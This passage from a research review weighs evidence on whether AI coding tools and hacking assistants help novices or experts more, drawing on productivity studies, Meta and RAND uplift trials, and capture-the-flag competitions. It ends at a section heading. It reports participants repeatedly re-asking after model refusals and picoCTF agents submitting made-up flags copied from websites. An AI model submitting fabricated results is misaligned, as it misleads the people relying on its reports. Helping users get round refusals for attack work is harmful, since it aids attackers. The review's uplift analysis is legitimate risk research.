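Comparing a trial of completion tools with a separate study of agents mixes the effect of the tool with differences in participants, tasks and measures of skill. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) partly avoids this problem by using much the same method for both. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Some adopted code completion in 2022. Others later adopted interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, or autonomous agents, which work on a task alone until they finish.

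The researchers compared each adopter's weekly commits, or saved changes to the code, with those of a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. By 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, code completion had raised commits by 36% and interactive agents had raised them by 109%. For autonomous agents, the researchers counted only the commits the agents wrote, which added 34% to the developers' previous output.

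They also divided developers into quarters by their earlier activity. The last column of the table is a rough calculation of each group's average activity times its percentage gain.

| Tool | Developers | Commits per week before | Gain | Extra commits per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Least active quarter | 0.9 | 85% | 0.8 |
| Completion | Most active quarter | 24.4 | 21% | 5.1 |
| Interactive agent | Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
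| Interactive agent | Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |
| Autonomous agent | Least active quarter | 0.3 | 105% | 0.3 |
| Autonomous agent | Most active quarter | 20.2 | 7% | 1.4 |

With all three tools, the least active developers had the largest percentage gains, while the most active added the most extra commits. Whether the data show levelling or amplification therefore depends on the scale, but the pattern did not reverse on either scale when agents replaced completion.

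These percentages are imprecise for the least active developers. Someone who averages 0.3 commits a week makes only about three during the 11-week baseline, so one commit more or fewer changes the percentage a lot. Demirer and colleagues found very little bias overall when they used a 52-week baseline instead. To avoid regression to the mean, they also grouped each pair of developers by the average of both people's earlier activity.

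A more serious weakness is that activity is an imperfect measure of skill. An excellent programmer who contributes to public projects only at weekends would fall in the least active quarter. The researchers also couldn't randomise who adopted each tool, and people may adopt an agent just as they start a big project. To check for this, they applied the same method to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects, which makes it unlikely that timing explains most of the gains.

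Commits rose by 199% among people who adopted Anthropic's agent Claude Code and by 43% among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent. This difference hints at amplification. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code, which people mostly operate by typing commands, may attract more sophisticated programmers who would benefit more from any tool. Claude Code may also just have been a better agent, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

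### Who checks the extra code

More commits don't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer and colleagues estimate that all three kinds of tool together raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar gap in 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, while the earlier assistants raised it by 5%, which was not statistically significant. But firms with agents didn't complete significantly more of their planned work, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%.

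Chen and Stratton attribute the shortfall to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent a larger share of the code back for changes. The reviewer is often a more senior developer, so a junior who submits far more AI-written code may look much more productive while using up a senior colleague's time. A study that counts each person's pull requests would then show the gap between juniors and seniors narrowing, even if the team gained little.

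A novice hacker working alone has no senior colleague to catch the agent's mistakes. If junior developers' gains from an agent depend partly on experts checking their code, coding studies will overestimate how much the same agent would help the novice hacker.

### Experience and the Cursor agent

The claim that agents favour experienced people draws heavily on a study of Cursor's built-in agent by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. His data covered tens of thousands of developers in 1,000 organisations, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). To estimate the effect on output, he compared 24 organisations that used Cursor with eight that didn't. Organisations accepted 39% more code changes each week after the agent became Cursor's default, and developers didn't undo significantly more of them.

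In Sarkar's study, developers with 6.6 more years of experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's code 6% more often, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary. The difference remained after Sarkar adjusted for role, industry and seniority. With code completion, by contrast, less experienced people accepted more suggestions. Cui and colleagues' data show a similar pattern at Microsoft, where the less productive half of developers accepted 25.9% of Copilot's suggestions and the more productive half accepted 24.2%.

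But a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a greater gain. A hypothetical expert might accept 80% of an agent's work and save ten minutes each time, while a novice accepts only 60% but gains more, because the agent writes programs the novice could never have written. A high rate can also result from either excellent instructions or a failure to check the output. The 39% rise doesn't show who gains more either, because it describes whole organisations rather than comparing their experienced and inexperienced members.

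Nearly two-thirds of developers' first messages asked the agent to write code, but developers with more experience were more likely to ask it to explain something or draw up a plan. A plan lets a person correct a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it, which could explain why experienced developers later accept more of the code. If so, part of their advantage is a habit that beginners could quickly copy, although beginners may not be able to tell whether a plan is good.

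Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise code written with substantial AI help and applied it to more than 80 million contributions to Python projects on GitHub. They estimate that AI was writing 30.1% of new Python functions in the United States by December 2024. The version published in *Science* in 2026 found that experienced developers captured nearly all of the gains from AI use.

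This is amplification, but most of the AI use behind it came before coding agents were common, so agents can't be the main cause. It also conflicts with the levelling at Microsoft. The Microsoft result is imprecise, but random assignment makes it a more trustworthy estimate of Copilot's effect. Daniotti and colleagues studied a much larger and more varied group, but those developers chose when to use AI, and the experienced ones may have chosen better moments or started more ambitious work at the same time.

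### Do skilled users of agents succeed more often?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise in the task and judged whether the session had succeeded. A "verified" success also needed hard evidence, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation.

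Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison held constant the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject, and whether the user had a software job. Most of the difference was between novices and intermediates.

Skill also mattered when sessions ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test. Experts turned 15% of their troubled sessions into verified successes, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups. This is probably the closest evidence from coding on the chance of rescue in the simple model of an operator and an agent, and on one way an operator can spoil a run, by stopping too soon.

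Experts also handed over more work at a time. An instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. One person can supervise more agents if each can do more before it needs attention. Theory suggests autonomous AI could favour the most knowledgeable people in this way.

Anthropic's data don't show whether experts gained more from the agent, because Anthropic couldn't observe what anyone would have achieved without it. The agent may have narrowed the experts' lead (levelling) or widened it (amplification), and the data are consistent with both.

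The expertise rating also has problems. Claude based it on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. These are largely signs of skill at using AI. They also come from the same transcript as the verdict on success, so someone may look more expert because the session went well. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells Claude Code, although a finding that novices get much less from the product doesn't obviously help sell it.

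### Domain skill, practice or harder tasks?

Many Claude Code users worked outside software, which helps to separate knowledge of programming from knowledge of the problem. A lawyer who wants a program to find missing clauses in contracts, for example, can recognise a wrong result without being able to read the code. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Both groups improved over the seven months, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

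Hacking offers fewer such shortcuts, because the domain skill is knowing how networks work and fail. Some people outside the profession have part of that skill. For example, a system administrator who has never attacked a network still knows how companies set up their machines, and might get more from a hacking agent than a programmer would. A trial that classes people only as hackers or non-hackers would miss any such difference.

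Practice with AI can matter as much as knowledge of the work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days on which highly skilled developers at a robotics company tried an agent on real tasks. The agent didn't help them complete more tasks, work faster or produce better functionality, and their inexperience with agents was a major factor. From the first day to the second, the agent-assisted code came closer to the unassisted code in quality and readability, but mostly not in functionality.

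Experienced people may also respond to better tools by attempting harder tasks. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a later study by Cursor and Sarkar of 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, in which better models led developers to use AI more and take on more demanding work. In Anthropic's data, the estimated value of a troubled session was roughly twice as high for the most expert users as for the least expert. Adjusting for value makes the comparison fairer, but a rough estimate of value is a poor measure of difficulty. If experts use agents to take on harder tasks, their success rate may stay the same even though they achieve much more.

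The evidence that agents have reversed levelling is therefore weak. Sarkar measured acceptance, Anthropic measured success without a comparison group, and Daniotti and colleagues found amplification before agents were common. Demirer and colleagues came closest to a direct test and found the same pattern for completion tools and agents. A randomised trial could settle the question by measuring how the gain from a coding agent varies between beginners and experts whose skill has been tested, but none seems to have done so. The evidence that skilled people still perform better with agents is considerably stronger.

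### How success is checked

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 pieces of AI-written code for three projects. They would not have accepted many of the changes that had passed the automated tests. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compared projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that didn't. The adopters worked much faster, but only for a while. Their code also became more complex and drew more automated warnings, and those increases lasted.

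In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), a survey of 99 experienced developers, 67 mentioned valuing qualities such as correctness and readability when using agents, and 35 mentioned speed. Part of experienced developers' advantage over novices is knowing which working code will cause problems later.

Hackers mostly don't need their code to last. If they need it only once to get into a system, it can be ugly, badly documented and impossible to maintain. An expert's sense of good design therefore adds little to the chance of capturing a flag, so a CTF exercise could show more levelling than a coding trial in which reviewers judge the work.

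However, developers have an advantage over offensive cyber operators during a task. They can run tests after each change, see which one failed and go back to an earlier version if the agent has broken something. A novice who does well with a coding agent because failed tests reveal its mistakes would get much less feedback inside someone else's network.

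## Controlled trials of people hacking with AI chatbots

Two studies have compared how far people of different skill levels get when they attack practice systems with and without AI. Meta ran one on its own employees in 2024, and RAND ran the other for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Both tested chatbot assistants rather than agents. In each study the less skilled group seemed to gain more, but the difference in gains could easily be due to chance.

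### Meta's study of its employees

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 3 405B, which Meta released that July, made people better at hacking. Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but weren't security experts.

Participants first spent an hour on a Hack The Box challenge with search engines but no AI. They then spent an hour on another challenge of similar difficulty and were encouraged to use Llama 3. The researchers divided each attack into phases, from scanning the network to gaining fuller control of the machine, and recorded how many phases each participant completed and how long each phase took.

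| Group | Phases completed with AI, compared with the first hour | Average time per phase |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s shorter |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s shorter |

None of these differences was statistically significant. No novice completed a whole challenge in either hour, and the phases they finished faster with AI wouldn't have taken them much longer without it.

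The paper calls the uplift "negligible" for both groups, which is a stronger conclusion than the data support. It acknowledges that the study could detect only large effects. If novices averaged one phase in the first hour, and each person's change between the two hours had a standard deviation of one phase, the gain of 0.22 phases among the 31 novices would have a 95% margin of error of 0.35. The true effect could then be anything from a 13% loss to a 57% gain.

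Novices said the AI reduced their mental effort and helped them learn faster. Experts were less impressed. One found it good at weighing possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try, and another said it often slowed the work down by being too helpful.

Waiting for answers may also have slowed the experts. One sample answer took 37 seconds to generate, and 30 such answers would take nearly a third of the hour. Someone who could have made progress alone loses more by waiting. Some volunteers may have let long answers run to the end because they wanted observers to see the complete output.

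### Practice and AI in the same hour

Because everyone worked without AI first, the second hour differed from the first in several ways at once. For each group,

change between hours = uplift + practice + difference between challenges + tiredness or time pressure

and the study measured only the total. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have reused methods they had learned in the first hour. They add that some participants may have felt more rushed in the second because it ran into scheduled meetings.

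Practice distorts the skill gradient if it helps one group more than the other. Novices probably learn more from their first hour on a hacking platform than professionals do. Meta would have gotten the same results if Llama 3 had no effect on anyone, but novices completed 22% more phases through practice and experts completed 6% fewer because they were tired. A harder second challenge would instead hide real gains from AI, and it might hold novices back more than experts.

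Regression to the mean can't explain the difference between the groups, because Meta classified people by their background rather than by their results in the first hour. A novice who had a lucky start would still have been counted as a novice.

A crossover design separates the effect of AI from the effect of practice by giving a random half of the participants AI in the first hour and the other half AI in the second. Suppose AI adds 3 points to a person's score and an hour of practice adds 2. People who get AI second score 5 points more with it than without it, and people who get it first score only 1 point more. Averaging the two differences gives 3 points, the true uplift from AI. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses a balanced crossover for a defensive task, repairing insecure code with or without an AI assistant.

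A crossover trial, in which each person works both with and without AI, is less reliable if people remember what the AI taught them. A novice who has just watched a chatbot plan an attack may do much better in the next hour without it, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Experts have less to learn, so the error would be larger for novices and would hide some of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups. Comparing separate groups with and without AI avoids this problem but needs more participants, because each person is tested under only one condition.

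### The RAND trial

Aguirre and colleagues randomly gave half of their 157 participants access to AI and compared them with the other half. Participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had up to eight hours, compared with one hour in Meta's study.

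The researchers divided participants into novices and a more skilled "technical" tier, which RAND describes as including people with some cybersecurity background. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Most of the estimated gains in completion rates across the three chains were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

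Nearly everyone scored zero on the harder chains, so those results show very little about how operator skill changes the benefit of AI. They also don't rule out a modest uplift. If none of 39 people completes a chain, the true completion rate could still be as high as about 7%, so AI could have raised novices' chances from 1% to 6% without any novice in the trial succeeding. That sixfold increase would matter a great deal if thousands of people were making attempts.

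Aguirre and colleagues treat the estimates of 18 and 5 points on the easiest chain as limited evidence of the levelling that other studies have found. Their caution is justified because the gap between the two estimates is much less certain than either estimate alone.

### How uncertain is the 13-point difference?

The following calculation is an illustration that uses assumed group sizes and completion rates. Suppose the 157 people fell evenly into four groups of about 39 (novices with and without AI, and technical participants with and without AI) and about 30% of each group completed the easiest chain. If a share p of n people succeeds, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. The 13-point difference depends on four such shares, so its standard error is

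√(4 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 39) ≈ 0.147

or nearly 15 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 29 points, which means that novices' uplift could be anywhere from 16 points lower than technical participants' to 42 points higher. Each group's own uplift would have a margin of about 20 points, so even the 18-point gain for novices would not be significant.

Other assumptions change the margin, but they don't make the difference significant:

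| Assumed groups and completion rates | 95% margin on the 13-point difference |
|---|---|
| Equal groups, 30% complete the chain in each | ±29 |
| Equal groups; novices rise from 10% to 28%, technical participants from 40% to 45% | ±28 |
| 120 novices and 37 technical participants, 30% complete the chain in each group | ±34 |
| Equal groups; nobody completes the chain without AI | ±14 |

The last row is the most favourable case for equal groups, because completion rates of zero add no chance variation from the groups without AI. The simple formula is rough at rates this extreme. If some participants never attempted the easiest chain, all of these margins would be wider.

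Under the assumptions in the first row, a trial of this size would have only about a 14% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points. Raising that chance to 80% would require roughly 1,560 people. Interaction terms in regressions are hard to estimate for the same reason.

On the first row's assumptions, someone who started with no view about who gains more should, given this result, think it about 80% likely that novices do, at least on this chain. But that probability includes even a tiny advantage for novices, so it gives little reason to expect a 13-point gap in another trial.

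### Help with getting started

Each attack chain contained a series of questions, and AI helped novices most on the first ones. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people basic skills, the motivation to keep going, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the chain.

Either kind can produce the same improvement in completion. Here is an invented chain of five questions:

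| Help from AI | First question | Each of the other four | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% | 16% |
| Onboarding | 75% | 80% | 31% |
| Execution | 45% | 91% | 31% |

With only the completion rates, researchers couldn't tell these cases apart. Recording progress on each question makes the difference visible.

Onboarding uplift would also help explain why novices seemed to gain more on the easiest chain. Someone who already answers the first question 90% of the time completes the invented chain 37% of the time. Perfect help with that question would raise this to 41%, a gain of 4 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the novice.

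On a harder chain, the novice's advantage from AI almost disappears. If each of the last four questions has a 20% chance of success instead of 80%, a novice with the same help at the start completes the chain about 0.1% of the time. Onboarding uplift could therefore explain both the apparent levelling on the easiest chain and the near-total failure on the harder ones. This explanation fits the estimates well, but they are too imprecise to confirm it.

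However, finding no extra uplift on later questions is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI changes who reaches them. Suppose 10 of 40 novices answer the first question without AI, and 6 of those 10 answer the second. With AI, 20 of 40 answer the first. Of the 10 who would have answered it without AI, 7 now answer the second, but only 4 of the 10 newcomers do, because they are weaker. The success rate on the second question among people who reached it falls from 60% to 55%, even though AI helped the original 10. Among all 40 novices, it rises from 15% to about 28%, but much of that increase comes from help with the first question.

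A trial could give some of the control group a short beginners' lesson to test whether AI gave novices knowledge or mainly stopped them from giving up. If the lesson produced most of the uplift that AI did, the chatbot would mostly be replacing material that a determined novice can already find online. Findings about motivation are harder to apply outside a trial, because a volunteer may stop when bored, while a criminal who expects to be paid may not. Aguirre and colleagues take the possibility that AI helps attackers persist for longer seriously enough to recommend that companies prepare for it.

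### When the model refuses

Half of the participants with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those (one in five of everyone with AI) had to follow up three or more times. The refusals made participants less efficient, so the trial probably underestimates what they could have done with equally capable models that never refused. However, it does measure the uplift an ordinary customer could get from commercial models with their safeguards in place.

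Refusals could also change how uplift varies with skill, because technical participants can often do a refused step themselves, while novices may be unable to continue. If so, refusals would reduce novices' uplift more, and models without safeguards would narrow the gap between the two groups more. But technical participants may also make more specific requests, which a model might be more likely to refuse. Researchers could help show which effect is larger by comparing refusal rates between skill tiers and recording what each participant did after a refusal.

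Meta tested Llama 3 without Llama Guard 3, the filter it released to block requests for help with cyberattacks. Its participants therefore had a weaker AI model than those in the other study but fewer obstacles to using it, which makes the two studies harder to compare.

### Comparing only people who finished

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants did so 1.4 times as fast. Aguirre and colleagues note that these results aren't statistically significant. The results could also be biased, even with more participants, because they include only people who finished. AI may have changed who finished, so the finishers with AI may not be comparable to those without it, even though random assignment made the full groups comparable.

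Suppose two of ten novices finish without AI, in 3 and 5 hours, for an average of 4. With AI, those two would take just as long, but two others who would have failed alone finish in an hour each because the chatbot gives them the solution. The average falls to 2.5 hours, so finishers with AI appear to be 1.6 times as fast, although AI didn't speed up anyone who would have finished without it.

The error can also go the other way. If the two additional finishers take 7 hours each, the average rises to 5.5 hours and AI seems to slow people down. The novices' speed ratio is more susceptible to this error because, in the trial's estimates, AI raised their completion rate by more than it raised technical participants'. The difference between 2.2 and 1.4 therefore adds little to the evidence for levelling.

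One solution is to count everyone who fails as having used the full eight hours. In the first example, the average for all ten novices then falls from 7.2 hours without AI to 5.8 with it. This average no longer measures how fast successful people work, but it compares the same kinds of people with and without AI. Another solution is to plot the share of everyone in each group who has finished by each hour.

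Wan and colleagues came close to this by plotting the share of phases that participants completed within a given number of minutes of starting them, which keeps unfinished phases in the comparison. But people usually have to finish one phase to start the next, so AI can still change who attempts the later ones.

### Experts and hard targets

The RAND trial studied lower-skilled attackers and no experts, so it shows how uplift changes with skill only from novices to technical participants. Uplift fell as skill rose within that range. It could keep falling among professionals, but it could just as well level off or rise again among people who know enough to correct the AI's mistakes.

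Meta's study did include experts, and its "novices" had technical backgrounds, so they may resemble RAND's technical participants more than RAND's novices. Together, the two studies don't establish that uplift falls across the whole range of skill. Novices gained more than technical participants in RAND's study, and Meta's technically trained novices gained more than its experts, but neither difference is statistically significant, and Meta's is confounded with practice. The studies also used different AI models and very different time limits, so a group's uplift in one can't serve as a starting point for the other.

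Neither study tested the combination most likely to favour experts. In the simple model of an operator and an agent, amplification appears on hard targets when the AI makes some useful progress and the expert can complete the attack. RAND's study had hard targets and fairly capable models but no experts, while Meta's had experts but a weak AI. When Wan and colleagues let Llama 3 models attack a practice machine on their own, every attempt to exploit a weakness failed in 85 test runs, so an expert working with such a model would have had little progress to build on.

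A trial that included experts would need both easy and hard tasks to avoid floor and ceiling effects. Professionals might solve RAND's easiest chain nearly every time without AI, but the harder chains might be a good test for them, since almost nobody less skilled could complete them.

### No randomised trial of agents yet

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned access to hacking agents among people at several skill levels. The nearest example, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), is a case study of one undergraduate with no hacking experience, who used an agent framework called Cybersecurity AI to try to approach the results of a national hacking competition. The student explored many strategies and spent little time on each. Without a comparison, the study can't show how much of this behavior was due to the agent, or whether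 an expert would have gained more from it.

AI developers don't seem to be running such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of seven AI companies, lists only one trial, in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that none of nine companies had conducted human uplift trials for the flagship models it assessed.

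The way companies define dangerous capabilities may partly explain this. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, the overview of cybersecurity testing lists six automated benchmarks and assessments led by experts, but no trial comparing people with and without the model. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity concerns attacks that a model can develop without human intervention, or carry out given only a general goal, so a trial of human operators wouldn't settle whether a model meets it. In biology, however, OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns meaningful help for novices, and the company refers to earlier laboratory studies of uplift.

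Expert-led tests don't show how much the results depend on the operator's skill. An expert who gets impressive results with a model may have contributed a lot or almost nothing, and nobody has measured what a novice would achieve with the same model on the same target.

Repeating the RAND trial with current agents would reveal little about how operators use them, because Claude Code has since solved every challenge in RAND's retest in under an hour with little guidance. A useful trial would need targets on which the agent often gets partway and then fails. It might also compare agents with chatbots instead of with no AI, to show whether switching from chatbots to agents helps novices or experts more. METR made a similar comparison between a newer model and an older one.

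RAND recommends making future tests harder by adding defenders who can detect an attack and respond. This would limit repeated guessing, but the results would depend partly on the defenders' skill. Researchers would therefore have to make sure that novices and experts, with and without AI, faced equally skilled defenders.

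## Hacking competitions in which people worked with AI

Competitions attract the skilled hackers missing from the RAND trial, and they often let people use stronger AI than Meta's volunteers had. They can show in detail how people with different levels of skill direct an AI system, but they provide much less evidence of how much the AI adds.

### A university competition with one assistant for everyone

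*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 people who entered a 24-hour competition on a university campus. The 17 challenges were new, so nobody could look up published solutions. Participants had a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude models. It could search a library of hacking notes, but participants ran the commands on their own machines and submitted the flags themselves.

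Before the competition, participants rated their knowledge of different kinds of hacking and reported how many security challenges they had solved with AI. Tang and colleagues used the ratings to measure domain skill and the number of challenges solved with AI to measure AI-use skill.

| Domain skill | AI-use skill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Highest scores |
| Low | High | 64% reached intermediate or high scores, and 91% solved more than one challenge |
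| High | Low | 2 of 3 people solved at most one challenge |
| Low | Low | 85% solved at most one challenge |

This suggests that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of hacking knowledge, but the groups are small. These percentages require at least 11 people in the second row and 13 in the last. That makes at least 24 people with low domain skill, but the researchers list only 22, so they may not have used the same cutoff between high and low each time. If the 64% is 7 of 11 people, its 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 89%.

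The measure of AI-use skill also includes some hacking skill, because someone who has solved ten security challenges with AI has probably learned something about hacking from them. The table may therefore partly show that people who have solved many challenges tend to solve more.

Everyone in the study had the assistant, so nobody knows what they would have scored without it, and the scores are compatible with both levelling and amplification. The 54 competitors outside the study can't serve as a control group because the researchers didn't choose them at random.

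### How experts and novices directed the assistant

Tang and colleagues collected 2,299 chat messages from 38 participants, and one trained coder labelled what people were doing in them. Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error. But during it, they most often handed over a whole challenge by pasting in its description with a short instruction such as "solve this".

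Higher-scoring teams tended to hand whole challenges to the AI early on, then split the remaining ones into smaller tasks and do more of the thinking themselves. Tang and colleagues suggest that these teams were collecting the easy points first. Lower-scoring teams started with specific questions, such as which command would produce a certain output, and later asked vaguer ones, such as what to try next. Being stuck may have been a cause of the vague questions as well as a result, since someone who has run out of ideas has little left to specify.

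The challenge author read six of the logs closely. Skilled participants told the assistant which weakness they suspected, what they had already noticed, and which error messages or results seemed relevant. One high-scoring team mentioned an apparently deliberate delay in a server's replies and included later findings in its next prompts. A lower-scoring team pasted in results with much less explanation. On hard challenges, people with low domain skill often gave too little information at the start and then spent many messages pursuing a wrong idea. Some repeatedly asked for the same explanation or just told the assistant to give them the flag.

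People with more AI-use skill used deliberate prompting methods more often (66% against 23%), most commonly working through a challenge with the AI in logical steps. They succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for people with less AI-use skill. These success rates exclude about a third of tasks, whose outcomes were unclear from the chats. Tang and colleagues don't compare people with equal hacking knowledge, so that knowledge could explain part of both the better prompts and the better results.

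The RAND trial left open whom a model's refusals hinder, and the logs provide a first indication. People with little AI-use skill received 91% of the refusals. One had asked for a person's social security number without explaining that this was part of an exercise. However, there were only 19 refusals in total, and the researchers don't break them down by domain skill.

#### Asking again and again

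The lowest-scoring teams, which also had the least domain knowledge, often asked the AI to solve a whole challenge and then asked again when it failed. About 23% of their whole-challenge requests led to another request for the same challenge. Tang and colleagues call this "answer shopping" and compare it to playing a slot machine.

These participants usually asked again in the same conversation without adding instructions, so the failed attempt stayed in the AI's context and made it more likely to repeat the mistake. It is unclear how often asking again worked, because the main text gives 13% as the success rate, well below novices' usual 27%, while the appendix defines the same 13% as the failure rate.

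Other beginners used the assistant to learn. One participant with no hacking experience kept asking for explanations and used the answers to give the AI better tasks. This person solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among people with no experience. They said they couldn't have solved those challenges without AI, and that their main limitation had been not knowing what to ask.

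#### Hardly anyone rejected a command

Most participants had said they preferred to understand a command before running it, but even those with high skill in both hacking and AI typically ran commands immediately and pasted the results back into the chat, with a median gap of 23 seconds. The median participant rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. Across all the logs, the coder found 23 rejections against 520 suggested commands and pieces of code, or about 4%, so a few people must have done most of the rejecting.

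These counts miss any commands that people silently ignored. Running a doubtful command is also more sensible in an exercise than in a real attack, where it could alert the defenders.

If even skilled participants rarely overruled the assistant, their advantage over novices can't have come mainly from blocking its bad suggestions. It more likely came from the information they gave it. In the simple model of an operator and an agent, giving such information counts as rescuing a run, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

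Some people didn't look at the AI's output at all. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe entrants in picoCTF, a large online competition run by Carnegie Mellon University, whose agents copied made-up flags from websites and submitted them. Several of these entrants contested their disqualification, saying they hadn't meant to cheat. A wrong flag is easy to detect, but that didn't help people who let their agents submit flags unsupervised.

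#### The same habits with more time

Tang and colleagues partly blame time pressure for people handing whole challenges to AI. But this was also common at CSAW, an international student-run event that gave teams ten days. In *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), an AI model classified 48 conversations between competitors and chatbots. It labelled 60% of them "AI-dependent", meaning that the chatbot led the problem-solving. Human reviewers checked 15 of the labels and agreed with 12.

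The AI-dependent conversations averaged fewer than two rounds of messages, while the seven in which the person and the chatbot reasoned together averaged about ten. Some of the AI-dependent conversations may have been short because the challenge was easy and the first answer was right. But even with a deadline of ten days instead of one, most people evidently didn't work through the problem with the AI.

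### Rescuing a stuck agent

A follow-up to Tang and colleagues' competition provides one of the few direct observations of skilled people helping an agent solve challenges it had failed alone. In a separate test, the best agent failed 5 of the 17 challenges when working alone. Its developers then retried those five with a person watching and stepping in, and solved two of them.

One of the two was a reverse engineering challenge, in which the solver has to work out what a program does without its source code. The agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a display on a machine without one. A person with reverse engineering experience told it to study the program's code instead. The person also supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and suggested that the agent look at more of the code, and the agent did the rest of the work.

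The helpers were the agent's own developers and already knew which challenges it had failed, which may partly explain the high rate of two rescues out of five. The agent had been allowed up to three attempts at each challenge, so another attempt without help might not have succeeded, but nobody checked. Nobody tested a novice in the same role either. A novice could have supplied the missing file, but might not have realised that the agent was wasting time.

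CSAW's results also hint that people can help agents with reverse engineering. Three teams that guided their agents achieved 4 of 9 possible solves in that category, while two teams that left their agents to work alone achieved none of 6. On web challenges, however, the agents working alone did better, with 3 of 6 possible solves against 3 of 9. With so few teams, one skilled entrant could explain either result.

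### One novice with an agent

Schachner's case study shows that an agent may add to a beginner's time and failed attempts. The student solved four of five challenges from Austria's national competition, but made more attempts on all five than the average competitor who answered a survey about the same challenges.

| Challenge | Student's time and attempts | Average competitor's time and attempts |
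|---|---|---|
| Beginner, exploiting a program | 7 hours, 19 attempts | 1.8 hours, 4.4 attempts |
| Easy, web | 1 hour, 5 attempts | 0.8 hours, 1.7 attempts |
| Easy, miscellaneous | 1 hour, 5 attempts | 2.3 hours, 2.7 attempts |
| Medium, cryptography | Unsolved after 10 hours and 20 attempts | 3.3 hours, 2.3 attempts |
| Hard, reverse engineering | 4 hours, 10 attempts | 7.7 hours, 5 attempts |

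The student seems to have relied partly on repetition instead of skill, which worked on four challenges and failed on the fifth. The beginner challenge took so long partly because the agent couldn't use one of its tools properly, and the student had to do a calculation by hand.

The student was one of the study's two authors and had worked in IT for about six years, so a complete beginner might have given up where the student didn't. The comparison also isn't between AI and no AI, because only 31% of the surveyed competitors said they had no experience of using AI in their work. The competitors reported their own times from the previous year's event, and only four answered for each of the last two challenges.

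### NeuroGrid and its two opposite trends

The largest comparison of hackers with and without AI comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition that Hack The Box held in November 2025. The company sells training in cybersecurity and the use of AI, and its report on the competition recommends that employers invest in both. According to the report, *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of the same 36 challenges. Some teams had only one member. In *Neurogrid CTF*, for example, diemoeve describes competing alone and finishing in the top four of the human-only event.

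| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate divided by human-only teams' | How much faster AI teams were |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 312% |

The AI teams' relative advantage in solve rate shrinks among higher-ranked teams, which suggests levelling, where AI narrows the skill gap. But their advantage in speed grows, until the best AI teams are about four times as fast as the best human-only teams. That suggests amplification, where AI widens the gap. In its press release, Hack The Box presents AI both as levelling the playing field and as speeding up elite teams most.

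#### How 3.2 becomes 1.7

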